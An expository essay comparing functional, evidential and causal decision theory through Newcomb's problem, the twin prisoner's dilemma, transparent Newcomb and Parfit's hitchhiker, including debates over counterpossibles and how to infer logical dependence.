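# How functional decision theory relates to evidential and causal decision theory

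## What do the three theories tell an agent to compute?

Under all three theories, evidential decision theory (EDT), causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should maximise expected utility. For each option, she multiplies the value she places on every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if she takes the option, and adds up the products. She then picks the option with the highest total. The theories differ over what "if she takes the option" means. In EDT it means "supposing she learned that she had taken it", in CDT "supposing she took it and only its physical effects followed", and in FDT "supposing her current reasoning resulted in that choice".

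In most everyday choices, the three theories assign the same expected utilities. They differ when something the agent cannot physically influence matches her choice, such as a good prediction of it or the choice of somebody who thinks exactly as she does. FDT, the newest of the three, agrees with EDT in some of these cases and with CDT in others, so philosophers and others have argued over whether it is a distinct theory or a restatement of one of the older two.

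EDT goes back to Richard Jeffrey's 1965 work. CDT goes back to Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981), David Lewis's *Causal decision theory* (1981) and James Joyce's 1999 work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* covers this history. Yudkowsky and Soares, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put forward FDT in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), and Levinstein and Soares argued for it in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), published in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

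### The shared template

A student deciding whether to study for an exam needs to use a separate probability of passing for each option. If she uses the same probability for both, she will conclude that she shouldn't study, because studying is wasted effort whether she passes or fails. In an example from Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Passing has a utility of 1 if she studies and 5 if she doesn't, and failing has a utility of −8 if she studies and −2 if she doesn't. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

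All three theories use that sum. They differ on whether the two probabilities, 90% and 20%, should measure how strongly studying indicates a pass or how much it helps to produce one. For an exam, the difference rarely matters.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the procedure that the three theories share. The agent starts with a model of the world. For each option, she modifies the model to represent what the world would be like if she took that option. They call the result her hypothetical for the option. She calculates the expected utility in each hypothetical and takes the option with the highest. They compare hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, because the agent builds them to evaluate options and need not believe them.

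Joyce proved a representation theorem that explains why the theories can have so much in common. It shows that anyone whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility. The theorem leaves open how the agent should suppose that she performs an act, so evidential and causal theorists can both use it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it also covers FDT.

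### Two problems that share a payoff table

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle that set off most of this literature, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a clear one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already made her prediction and left. She put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. The agent knows how the boxes were filled and how accurate the predictor has been.

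The second problem is the twin prisoner's dilemma. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, unable to communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way, from the same considerations. In both problems the dollar amounts stand for utility, so a second million is worth as much as the first.

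With these payoffs one table serves for both:

| | Predictor expected one box / twin cooperates | Predictor expected two boxes / twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box / cooperate** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes / defect** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Within either column the lower row is better by $1,000, so two-boxing (or defecting) *dominates* the alternative. Yet the agent can be fairly sure that she will end up in the top left cell or the bottom right one, and the top left is far better. Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems share more than their payoffs, and that each twin in effect faces Newcomb's problem, with the other twin in the predictor's place.

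### Conditioning and intervening

A small graph of Newcomb's problem shows exactly how the theories differ. The agent deliberates by computing a decision function, a mathematical function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. In the graph, F is the function's output, A is her physical act, and V is her winnings.

```
                    +---->  A: her act  ------+
                    |                         |
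F: output of her ---+                         +---->  V: winnings
decision function   |                         |
                    +---->  the prediction  --+
```

The act and the prediction agree because both trace back to F, and the two of them settle the winnings. (A causal decision theorist would label the first node "predisposition" and think of it as an earlier physical state of the agent. The shape of the graph stays the same.)

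Conditioning on A = one box means revising every probability as one would on learning that the agent had taken one box. The act is evidence about what F returns, since an agent who one-boxes very probably has a decision function that returns "one box", and what F returns is evidence about the prediction. The revision therefore goes backwards along the arrow from F to A and then forwards from F to the opaque box. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes this route as a backdoor path from the decision to the utility.

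Intervening is a different operation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised and wrote as do(A = one box). It sets the act A from outside the model, deletes the arrow leading into A, and recalculates only the variables downstream of A. In this graph the winnings are downstream of the act but the prediction is not, so the prediction's probability does not change.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a simple case in which the two operations produce different results. A sensible agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. An observer who learned that she took the $1 bill would suspect that she had a good reason, perhaps a strange man nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. If one instead sets her act to "take the $1 bill" and leaves the surroundings unchanged, she ends up $99 worse off than if she had taken the $100 bill.

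The operations also require different evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues point out. One can estimate the conditional probabilities by watching similar agents face the same problem and recording what they did and what they won. Estimating the interventional probabilities requires something like a randomised trial, in which an experimenter assigns acts to agents at random. In Newcomb's problem, the experimenter would also have to hide the assignments from the predictor, because a predictor who foresaw them could fill the boxes to match.

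Under each of the three theories, the agent calculates a different quantity for every available act a, then takes the act with the highest value. E stands for expectation, the probability-weighted average.

- EDT: E[V | A = a]
- CDT: E[V | do(A = a)]
- FDT: E[V | do(F = a)]

EDT conditions on the act, while CDT intervenes on it. FDT also intervenes, but one node further back, on the output of the agent's algorithm. Levinstein and Soares summarize this in *Cheating Death in Damascus* as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." If the agent has already made observations, EDT and CDT condition on those too, whereas FDT uses them only to select which output to intervene on, a feature known as updatelessness. The agent observes nothing relevant in Newcomb's problem or the twin dilemma, so the short formulas suffice for both.

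### Subjunctive dependence

The FDT formula gives a distinctive answer in Newcomb's problem only because an arrow runs from F to the prediction. This arrow needs defending, because a function's output is not a physical event and the predictor made her prediction before the agent chose.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend this with the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, perhaps of different designs, that each compute 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees the first display 7336 can be nearly certain that the second does too, although neither affects the other. Both show 7336 because that is the sum. Calculators on Earth also share a history, but an alien calculator whose makers had discovered arithmetic independently would match just as well. When two physical systems compute the same function in this way, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of each *subjunctively depends* on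 that function.

They then apply the idea to the predictor. To forecast what the agent will do, the predictor must have some representation of her, such as a mental model, a page of notes or a computer simulation. If the agent is deterministic and the representation is perfect, it will return the same act as the agent's own deliberation, for the same reason that the calculators agree. If the representation is good but flawed, the dependence is weaker but remains, just as the calculators' outputs would still be linked if a stray cosmic ray occasionally made one of them err.

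Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, what she writes depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something else if it had displayed something else. Coincidence does not create subjunctive dependence. Suppose the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the scribe had bought a green one, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink. FDT therefore has an agent vary her output together with everything that subjunctively depends on it, and hold everything else fixed. Its proponents have not found a general way to tell what depends on a mathematical output.

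### Newcomb's problem worked three ways

Yudkowsky and Soares run the problem with three imaginary agents: Eve, who follows EDT, Carl, who follows CDT, and Fiona, who follows FDT.

Eve conditions on each act in turn. The probability that the opaque box is full is 0.99 given that she takes only that box, and 0.01 given that she takes both.

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

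Eve takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for her first figure. The probabilities they give yield $990,000, which is the figure they print for Fiona.) She would do the same with a much less reliable predictor. At 95% accuracy, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives expected values of 950,000 for taking one box and 51,000 for taking both. If the predictor is equally good at spotting both kinds of agent, she prefers one box whenever its accuracy is above 50.05%.

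Eve can't evaluate an act that she is certain she won't take. The probability of an outcome conditional on an act is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the act, so it is undefined when the act has probability zero. If Eve starts out certain that she will take both boxes, she can't assign a value to taking one, and she takes both. The calculation above therefore assumes that she gives each act a nonzero probability.

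Carl intervenes on his act, which leaves the probability that the opaque box is full where it was. Call that probability p.

- One box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more whatever p is, so Carl doesn't need to estimate p. A thought experiment from the same textbook shows why his reasoning is appealing. A friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would leave the agent better off. She will signal "take both" whether the box is full or empty. An agent who already knows what a fully informed friend would advise seems to have no reason to do anything else.

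Carl can follow this argument about himself, and so can the predictor. Once Carl is sure that he will take both boxes, he should set p at about 0.01. He then values two-boxing at $11,000, as Eve does, but they disagree about one-boxing. Carl values it at $10,000, because he keeps p at about 0.01 when he imagines taking only one box, and Eve values it at $990,000.

Fiona intervenes on the output of her decision function. Her act and the prediction both depend on it, so both change. With do(F = one box), she takes only the opaque box, which is full with probability 0.99, for an expected $990,000. With do(F = two boxes), she takes both boxes and the probability that the opaque box is full falls to 0.01, for an expected $11,000, so she chooses one box.

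Fiona's figures are the same as Eve's, but she reasons differently. Eve treats her choice as evidence about the opaque box, because the predictor has usually filled it for people who one-box. Fiona treats the prediction as depending on the same computation that she is carrying out. She doesn't switch to two-boxing at the last moment, even though she can foresee that she will one-box and is therefore 99% sure that the million is already there. To evaluate switching, she has to imagine her decision function returning "two boxes", and in that hypothetical the opaque box is probably empty.

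The three agents split the same way in the twin dilemma. Eve's twin is exact, so the probability that their choices match, conditional on either choice of hers, is 1. She compares $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting, and cooperates. Fiona and her twin share the same decision function, so she compares the same two amounts and also cooperates. Carl holds his twin's choice fixed and defects, because defecting gains him $1,000 whatever his twin does. His twin reasons identically, and each gets $1,000.

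Carl and Fiona disagree here because they differ on what it means to change a decision. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this by modelling the twins as two programs with identical source code, each compiled into a policy that determines how the program acts. Intervening on one program's policy could mean changing the result of that single compilation, which leaves the other program's policy unchanged. It could also mean changing how the code compiles wherever it is compiled, which changes the twin's policy too. MacDermott and colleagues call the first notion of causality physical and the second logical. CDT in its usual form relies on the first and FDT on the second. EDT recommends cooperation under either notion, because one twin's choice is evidence about the other's.

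## Is functional decision theory a form of causal decision theory?

CDT and FDT agents both choose by intervening, but they disagree about how far the effects of an intervention reach. FDT can therefore look like CDT with a wider notion of causation. Yudkowsky and Soares encourage this reading by defining FDT with the analogy that FDT is to subjunctive dependence as CDT is to causal dependence. They describe FDT's criterion as similar in form to CDT's, but they also say that the adjustments needed to get from CDT to FDT "are not small".

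### What the two theories share

Followers of causal and functional decision theory both use Pearl's do-operator, which changes a graph in a way that preserves some correlations and cuts others. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist intervenes on the act. This cuts the act's correlation with the prediction but keeps its correlation with the number of boxes the agent carries away. A functional decision theorist keeps both correlations, because she intervenes on a node upstream of both the act and the prediction. Both theorists would cut a correlation that was merely coincidental. An evidential decision theorist conditions on the act instead of intervening, so she keeps every correlation.

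Each way of building hypotheticals also has its own notion of dominance. Causal decision theorists defend two-boxing by holding the prediction fixed, so that taking both boxes yields an extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent could instead hold fixed that the prediction nearly always matches her function's output, and then switching from one box to two makes her poorer. They conclude that dominance can't decide between the theories.

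Joyce's representation theorem gives the analogy some formal support. The theorem leaves open what constraints apply to the probability of an outcome o in the agent's hypothetical for an act a. An evidential theorist sets this probability equal to the ordinary conditional probability of o given a, and a causal theorist requires the hypotheticals to respect causal structure. Yudkowsky and Soares require them to respect logical structure as well, and call FDT a "cousin" of CDT on this basis.

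The theorem alone can't show that FDT is closer to CDT than to EDT, because it applies to EDT in the same way. If FDT is closer to CDT, that is because its proponents use graph surgery to fill in the free parameter.

### What changes

The two theories apply the surgery to different variables. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference using Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. The word "banana", for example, contains three tokens of one letter type, "a". Carl, who follows causal decision theory, intervenes on a token, "my body takes one box", whereas Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, intervenes on a type, "this function, given these inputs, returns 'one box'". In the twin dilemma, the two prisoners' choices are tokens of one type, so Carl imagines changing only his own choice and Fiona imagines changing both.

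Fiona therefore needs a different graph, with variables for the outputs of mathematical functions. For example, a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048 would have nearly all its probability on 7336. The graph also needs arrows from these variables to the calculators, twins and predictors whose behaviour depends on them. One variable stands for the output of her own decision function when it takes this model as input. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this circularity is harmless, because Fiona can have a variable for the output without knowing its value, and a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

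Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred a more general operator that takes any logical sentence and adjusts the agent's probabilities to fit a world where the sentence is true. With it, one could ask how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They don't know how to define such an operator, so they assume that the agent already has a graph of the logical dependencies, just as a CDT agent already has a causal graph. Pearl's do-operator then works on this graph as it does on a causal one. FDT's formula looks so much like CDT's partly because this assumption skips the hard part, which is working out the logical dependencies.

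MacDermott and colleagues go further and define FDT as a version of CDT with two changes. The agent chooses a decision rule, which assigns an act to every possible observation, instead of choosing a single act as in CDT. She also understands causation logically instead of physically. She maximises E[V | do(R = r)], where R is the rule. Yudkowsky and Soares use a formula in which the agent chooses only an act for the observation at hand, though they say they prefer the version in which she chooses a whole rule.

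Of the two changes, choosing a rule is enough by itself to produce one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, even with physical causation. The predictor bases her forecast on the agent's rule, so the rule physically affects the forecast. In the twin dilemma, one twin's rule has no physical effect on the other's, so the agent cooperates only if she also counts logical dependence as causation. The twin dilemma is therefore the purer test of whether logical dependence can play the role of causation.

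The researcher Scott Garrabrant had earlier treated the agent's view of what she controls, her body or an algorithm, as a separate dimension on which decision theories differ. MacDermott and colleagues treat it as part of the notion of causality. They argue that this view makes no difference to an agent who conditions on her decision, because evidence about what she decides here and now is also evidence about what agents like her decide, and vice versa. Only an agent who intervenes has to specify which of these she is changing. On their account, then, Carl and Fiona disagree within causal decision theory.

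### Supposing the impossible

A function that returns "one box" on a given input does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. When Fiona asks what would happen if her function returned "two boxes", she is therefore considering a *counterpossible*, a conditional whose antecedent is logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

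Yudkowsky and Soares consider a way to avoid counterpossibles. The agent could ask what would happen if she used a different decision function, which is an ordinary possibility. She could estimate how well she would do with each function on a list and imitate the best. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this because the predictor has modelled the function that the agent really uses. They argue that, to make the prediction match the choice, the agent would have to imagine the predictor forecasting as if the real function behaved like the substitute, which is again a counterpossible.

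Wolfgang Schwarz, whose textbook contains the exam example, was not persuaded that FDT needs counterpossibles. He refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He asks why the agent couldn't suppose something contingent, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem". This seems a fair question for Newcomb's problem, because if the agent had been of a different kind, a predictor who studied her would have forecast accordingly. The suggestion works less well for twins, because one twin could have been a different kind of agent while the other was just as she is. To make both change together, the agent has to suppose something about the function they share.

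Schwarz also doubts that anyone has a workable model of impossible suppositions. Mathematicians make such suppositions in proofs by contradiction, as when they suppose that there is a largest prime and derive an absurdity. They accept whatever follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If Fiona reasoned this way about her function returning "two boxes", she would conclude that the opaque box would be empty, that it would hold a million dollars, and that it would contain a round square. She needs a way to suppose it without accepting every consequence.

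If she stops short, however, she may lose the support of Joyce's theorem, which assumes that an agent's probabilities stay coherent when she supposes an act. Presumably she remains certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something it refutes. Her probabilities are then incoherent, because a coherent agent who is certain of some premises is also certain of whatever they entail. Schwarz finds a second mismatch in blackmail cases. Suppose a blackmailer approaches only people she expects to pay. If the victim's function returned "refuse", the blackmailer would probably never have approached the victim, who would have had nothing to refuse. So on the supposition that the function returns "refuse", the victim probably doesn't refuse, which conflicts with another of the theorem's conditions. These objections seem to defeat the claim that the theorem covers FDT as it stands, since Yudkowsky and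 Soares appeal to its generality without checking these conditions. Someone might still prove a similar theorem for FDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty with counterpossibles as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs only a narrow range of counterpossibles, mostly about how other people's predictions would differ, and humans handle those fairly well. The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks, because they don't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas Fiona is almost sure that her function returns "one box" and still has to evaluate the alternative.

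*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an undated essay on a personal website, raises a different objection. Logicians can model impossible antecedents, according to the essay, but FDT's proponents don't specify what else changes when a logical fact does. Suppose that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. If the rest of arithmetic stays the same, subtracting equal amounts from both sides shows that 0 is not equal to 0, and then that no number equals itself. Alternatively, the plus sign might stand for a different function, defined piecewise. "Intervene on the sum" doesn't specify which of these very different worlds is meant.

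Schwarz raises the same issue for decisions. Suppose that FDT recommends one act in one problem and another act in a second problem. Schwarz asks whether an agent who supposes that the first recommendation is different can hold the second fixed. If she can't, she might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares have a formal answer. Their graph has a separate variable for the function's output on each set of inputs, so an intervention on one output doesn't change the others unless the graph contains an arrow between them. But whoever draws the graph still has to decide whether to include that arrow.

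### Finding the logical arrows

Pearl worked out how to infer causal relationships from observation and experiment. An experimenter can test a drug by giving it to randomly chosen patients, but she can't assign a random value to 6288 + 1048. Editing a program and running it again doesn't vary the original function's output either, because the edited program computes a different function. Yudkowsky and Soares call the task of inferring subjunctive dependence from evidence "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory", and they aren't sure Pearl's framework can solve it. MacDermott and colleagues think nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent could learn what it needs to know.

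Vivek Hebbar tried to fill the gap in *Operationalizing FDT*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong on 13 March 2026. He begins with the do-operator and a problem known as Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue a traveller from the desert only if he predicts that she will pay him once they reach town. Hebbar sets the value of rescue at 1,000 and the cost of paying at 1. An FDT agent should compare the 999 she gets if her algorithm outputs "pay" with the 0 she gets if it doesn't, and so she should pay. By the time she decides, however, she is already in town and can see that the driver rescued her.

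Physical causation never creates this difficulty, because the effects of an act lie in the future and the agent can't have observed them. If she applies the do-operator by cutting the arrows into her act and conditioning on it, she gets the same result whether or not she first forgets everything downstream. With logical arrows, forgetting matters, because the rescue is downstream of her algorithm's output and she has already seen it. If she keeps that observation, she compares 999 for paying with 1,000 for not paying, and she doesn't pay.

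Hebbar also asks whether the operator should cut the incoming arrows at all. He tests this with an agent who has found a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money isn't logically upstream of her survival, though it would be good news about it. The two choices give four candidate operators:

| | Keep observations of downstream facts | Forget them |
|---|---|---|
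| **Cut the incoming arrows** | Doesn't pay the driver | Pays the driver, doesn't burn the $10 |
| **Leave them in place** | Doesn't pay the driver (this is EDT) | Pays the driver, burns the $10 |

An agent who keeps her observations could still pay the driver if she had a separate practice of acting on commitments she would have wanted to make. Hebbar wants an operator that works without such a practice, which leaves the two in the right-hand column. He says it is unclear which is better, although his final recipe cuts the arrows. He describes the operator that leaves the arrows in place as giving a variant of EDT. So requiring the agent to pay the driver doesn't settle whether the resulting theory is a form of CDT.

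Some logical facts seem to produce others. For example, the fact that an agent's algorithm one-boxes seems to explain why the million is in the box, and not the other way round. Hebbar proposes to detect such relations through conditional independence. In Newcomb's problem, the act and the prediction are correlated, but someone who already knew the output of the decision function would learn nothing about one from the other. Every causal graph implies a pattern of such independences, so an agent could check a proposed logical graph against her probabilities. Hebbar acknowledges the known limit that different graphs can imply the same pattern but different effects of interventions. With only two correlated facts, for example, the probabilities don't determine which way the arrow between them points. He expects real graphs to contain some further fact that reveals the direction, but he doesn't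 prove this.

The simplest source for these probabilities is the agent's own model of the world. Any agent with limited computing power is unsure of some logical facts, so she needs joint probabilities for them anyway. But if she already gives a fact probability 1, it is independent of everything else in her model, and she loses the evidence for arrows to or from it. To recover that evidence, she would have to forget the fact or return to an earlier state of mind, and Hebbar has no specific method for this.

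A *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them step by step, would make the idea of returning to an earlier state more precise. One could go back to a step at which the fact was still uncertain. But the correlations may change as the algorithm learns, so the graph could depend on which step one chooses.

Hebbar's remaining proposal, which needs no artificial ignorance, borrows from algorithmic information theory, where two strings share information if the shortest program that prints both is shorter than their separate shortest programs combined. By analogy, two facts would be dependent if the shortest proof of both were shorter than their separate shortest proofs combined. Since people often become confident of a fact without a proof, Hebbar would extend the measure to heuristic arguments. He hasn't checked that it gives intuitively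 correct graphs. A commenter on the post points out that the measure detects only positive dependence, not facts that count against each other. One can always prove two facts together by writing out both proofs, so a proof of one never makes the other harder to prove. The measure is also symmetrical, so the direction of the arrows would again have to come from patterns among several facts.

In Hebbar's procedure, the agent guesses the graph intuitively, checks the guess against the conditional independences, revises it until it fits them, and then applies the operator. Hebbar concedes that a proper formalisation would remove the guess. For now, the procedure can expose some bad graphs, but the agent must already have a sense of what depends on what to make the first guess.

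### Schwarz's verdict and the best reply

Gibbard and Harper, Joyce and other causal theorists hold that the value of an act depends on what would happen if the agent performed it. Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares often write as if they agreed and merely had unusual views about what would happen, which would make FDT a special case of CDT. He thinks those views would be hard to defend. Suppose the opaque box is replaced by a transparent one, and the agent can see that it is empty. People would ordinarily say that she would get nothing if she took only that box, however well one-boxers do in the long run. Schwarz allows that when the predictor is very reliable, people can interpret that statement in a "backtracking" sense, in which a different choice would have meant a different past.

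The blackmail case gives Schwarz a stronger reason to reject the special-case reading. FDT favours refusal largely because of scenarios in which the blackmailer never makes a threat and the victim therefore never refuses. These can't be scenarios that would happen if she refused, since it is trivially true that if she refused, she would refuse. The victim is instead working out what would happen if her function returned "refuse", and Schwarz recommends that FDT's proponents say only that. He seems to be right, since FDT's formula intervenes on F and not on A. FDT has the form of CDT, but its options are outputs instead of acts.

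Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the objection that nobody can control the output of a mathematical function. In a deterministic world, a physical agent can take only one act, yet causal theorists tell her to imagine several and choose the best. FDT's proponents tell her to do the same with the outputs of her function. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any principled objection to controlling the function's output would also show that a deterministic agent can't control her physical act. This is a strong answer to the charge that FDT agents are deluded about their powers, but it doesn't make the two kinds of hypothetical equally well understood. A deterministic agent could have acted differently, without contradiction, if the past had been different, whereas no difference in the past would change what a given function returns for a given input.

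Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that causal theorists rely on impossible hypotheticals. If Carl meets a perfect predictor and leaves with $1,000, he will say that he would have got nothing by one-boxing, which means that a perfect predictor would have made a mistake. Schwarz denies that CDT involves anything impossible. He says that when a causal theorist imagines one-boxing, she also imagines that her decision function returns "one box". That is a good answer if the predictor is fallible, because the prediction could then have been wrong.

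Exact copies are a harder case for the causal theorist. In an example from *Operationalizing FDT*, someone runs three identical simulations of a deterministic agent, each with a button. If at least two copies press, the agent gets $1,000. If exactly one presses, she loses $1. A CDT agent who expects the other copies not to press doesn't press either, because she thinks she would lose $1. But identical deterministic copies in identical circumstances can't make different choices, so she is avoiding a penalty that she could never incur. She can make her hypothetical consistent by supposing that her own copy runs a different program, but then she is basing her choice on a situation that she knows she isn't in. Hebbar grants that FDT agents also consider impossible situations, and says only that theirs seem more reasonable to him in these cases.

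### What the label commits one to

Anyone who calls FDT a form of CDT is committed to evaluating options by intervention, which requires a graph as well as probabilities. They must ignore correlations that the graph doesn't trace to the variable they set. They must also explain the graph's logical arrows, which a causal theorist who deals only in physical influence doesn't need to do.

Fiona needn't believe that choices affect the past. She knows that no signal travels from her act to the prediction. She also needn't believe that mathematical functions exist as objects in their own right. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on that and say that they speak of such objects only to simplify the exposition. She can't assume that the arguments for CDT, such as those from dominance or Joyce's theorem, carry over unchanged.

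Whether FDT should be called a causal decision theory depends on how broadly one uses the word "causal". Schwarz, crediting John Collins, remarks that "causal decision theory" is a poor name for a theory whose conditionals don't track causal dependence. Someone who reserves "causal" for physical influence will call FDT a rival to CDT with the same form, while someone who applies it to any dependence through which an intervention propagates will call FDT a version of CDT. Both would calculate the same expected utilities from the same graph.

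## Which disagreements come from updating rather than from dependence?

Fiona, the FDT agent, differs from Carl, the CDT agent, in two ways. Her model includes logical arrows, and she doesn't condition on what she has observed, whereas Carl does. Either difference could explain why they disagree about a case, and an objection to one may not apply to the other. Ordinary Newcomb's problem doesn't show how much conditioning on observations matters, because the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing. In the version with transparent boxes, the agent sees what both boxes contain before choosing, so conditioning on observations can affect the choice.

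### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In this variant, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes. One holds $1,000. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, put $1,000,000 in the other if and only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing it full, would take only that box. The agent sees the million and must decide whether to leave the $1,000 behind.

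Carl takes both boxes, as before. Eve, the EDT agent, took one box in the ordinary problem, but here she also takes both. She can see the million, so her act is no longer evidence about whether it is there. Given a full box, she expects $1,001,000 from taking both and $1,000,000 from taking one, as Carl does.

Fiona takes one box. Her graph has separate variables for what her function returns when she sees a full box, F(full), and when she sees an empty one, F(empty). The predictor forecasts F(full), and that forecast determines whether the box is full, and therefore which of the two outputs determines what Fiona does. Fiona intervenes on F(full) if she sees a full box and on F(empty) if she sees an empty one, but she doesn't condition on what she saw in either case. So when she imagines F(full) being "take both", she imagines that the predictor probably foresaw this and left the box empty,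 in which case F(full) doesn't control her act.

A full rule for this problem assigns an act to each observation, so there are four rules. Before the predictor makes her forecast, they have these expected winnings:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
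| Take both | Take both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,010 |

Fiona follows the rule in the top row, while Carl and Eve take both boxes whatever they see. Fiona can decide what to do with a full box without knowing what she would do with an empty one, because leaving the $1,000 behind when the box is full gains her more than $979,000 either way.

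The problem includes the words "upon seeing it full" because of the rule in the bottom row. Suppose the predictor instead had to forecast whether the agent will take one box. If she forecast one box, she would fill the box, and an agent following the bottom rule would take both. If she forecast two, she would leave the box empty, and the agent would take one. No predictor could be accurate about such an agent. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making predictions depend on the agent's rule and never on the agent's act. Otherwise the act would depend on the prediction the agent sees and the prediction would depend on the act, forming a loop, which their graphs can't contain.

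### Whether to act as one would have committed to act

Before the prediction, Carl and Eve would each accept a binding commitment to take only the one box if they see it is full, since this would raise their expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had. Fiona gets the benefit without having to foresee the problem or pay for a binding device.

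They add an argument about information. Eve would pay for a blindfold, because if she can't see inside the box she faces the ordinary problem, where she takes one box and expects $990,000. It seems odd for a rational agent to pay to avoid learning something true and relevant. Carl wouldn't pay for the blindfold, since he takes both boxes with or without it. In this problem, the argument about information therefore counts only against EDT, while the argument about commitment applies to both EDT and CDT.

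In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz replies that an agent who can already see the million does better by taking both boxes. One-boxers do better only if the comparison also includes how likely different agents are to face a full box. He grants that somebody designing an agent should care about this, but he doesn't think it makes one-boxing the right choice for an agent who already sees the million. The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether an agent who has made an observation still has any reason to follow the rule that was best before it.

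Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues only travellers who will pay, has the same form. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the fare is $1,000, death in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being rescued corresponds to finding the box full, and paying corresponds to leaving the $1,000. If death counts as zero, a traveller who will pay expects 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and one who won't expects 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Both figures are $1,000 lower than in transparent Newcomb because the traveller already owns her $1,000, so it isn't counted as winnings. The gap between the rules is the same $979,010. Once in town, Carl and Eve see nothing to gain by paying. The driver can tell this in advance and usually leaves them behind.

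Many people nevertheless want to pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that these people are responding to how the stories are told, since the box story describes a pile of money and the hitchhiker story a death in the desert. They also point out that refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. This may justify the different answers, because a traveller who cares about not betraying the driver has a reason to pay that doesn't apply to leaving $1,000 in a box. Even Carl might pay for that reason. The hitchhiker problem therefore tests attitudes to updating only in people who can set gratitude and honesty aside.

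### Six theories

MacDermott and colleagues treat dependence and updating as separate choices. On dependence, a theory is *evidential* if the agent conditions on her decision, *causal* if she intervenes on it in a graph of physical causes, and *functional* if she intervenes in a graph that also has logical arrows. On updating, an *updateful* agent chooses an act and conditions on her observations, while an *updateless* agent chooses a whole rule and doesn't condition on them. Combining the choices gives six theories. With A for the act, R for the rule, O for the observations and V for the winnings, an agent maximises one of these quantities:

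- EDT: E[V | A = a, O = o]
- CDT: E[V | do(A = a), O = o], with physical arrows only
- Updateful FDT: E[V | do(A = a), O = o], with logical arrows too
- Updateless EDT: E[V | R = r]
- Updateless CDT: E[V | do(R = r)], with physical arrows only
- FDT: E[V | do(R = r)], with logical arrows too

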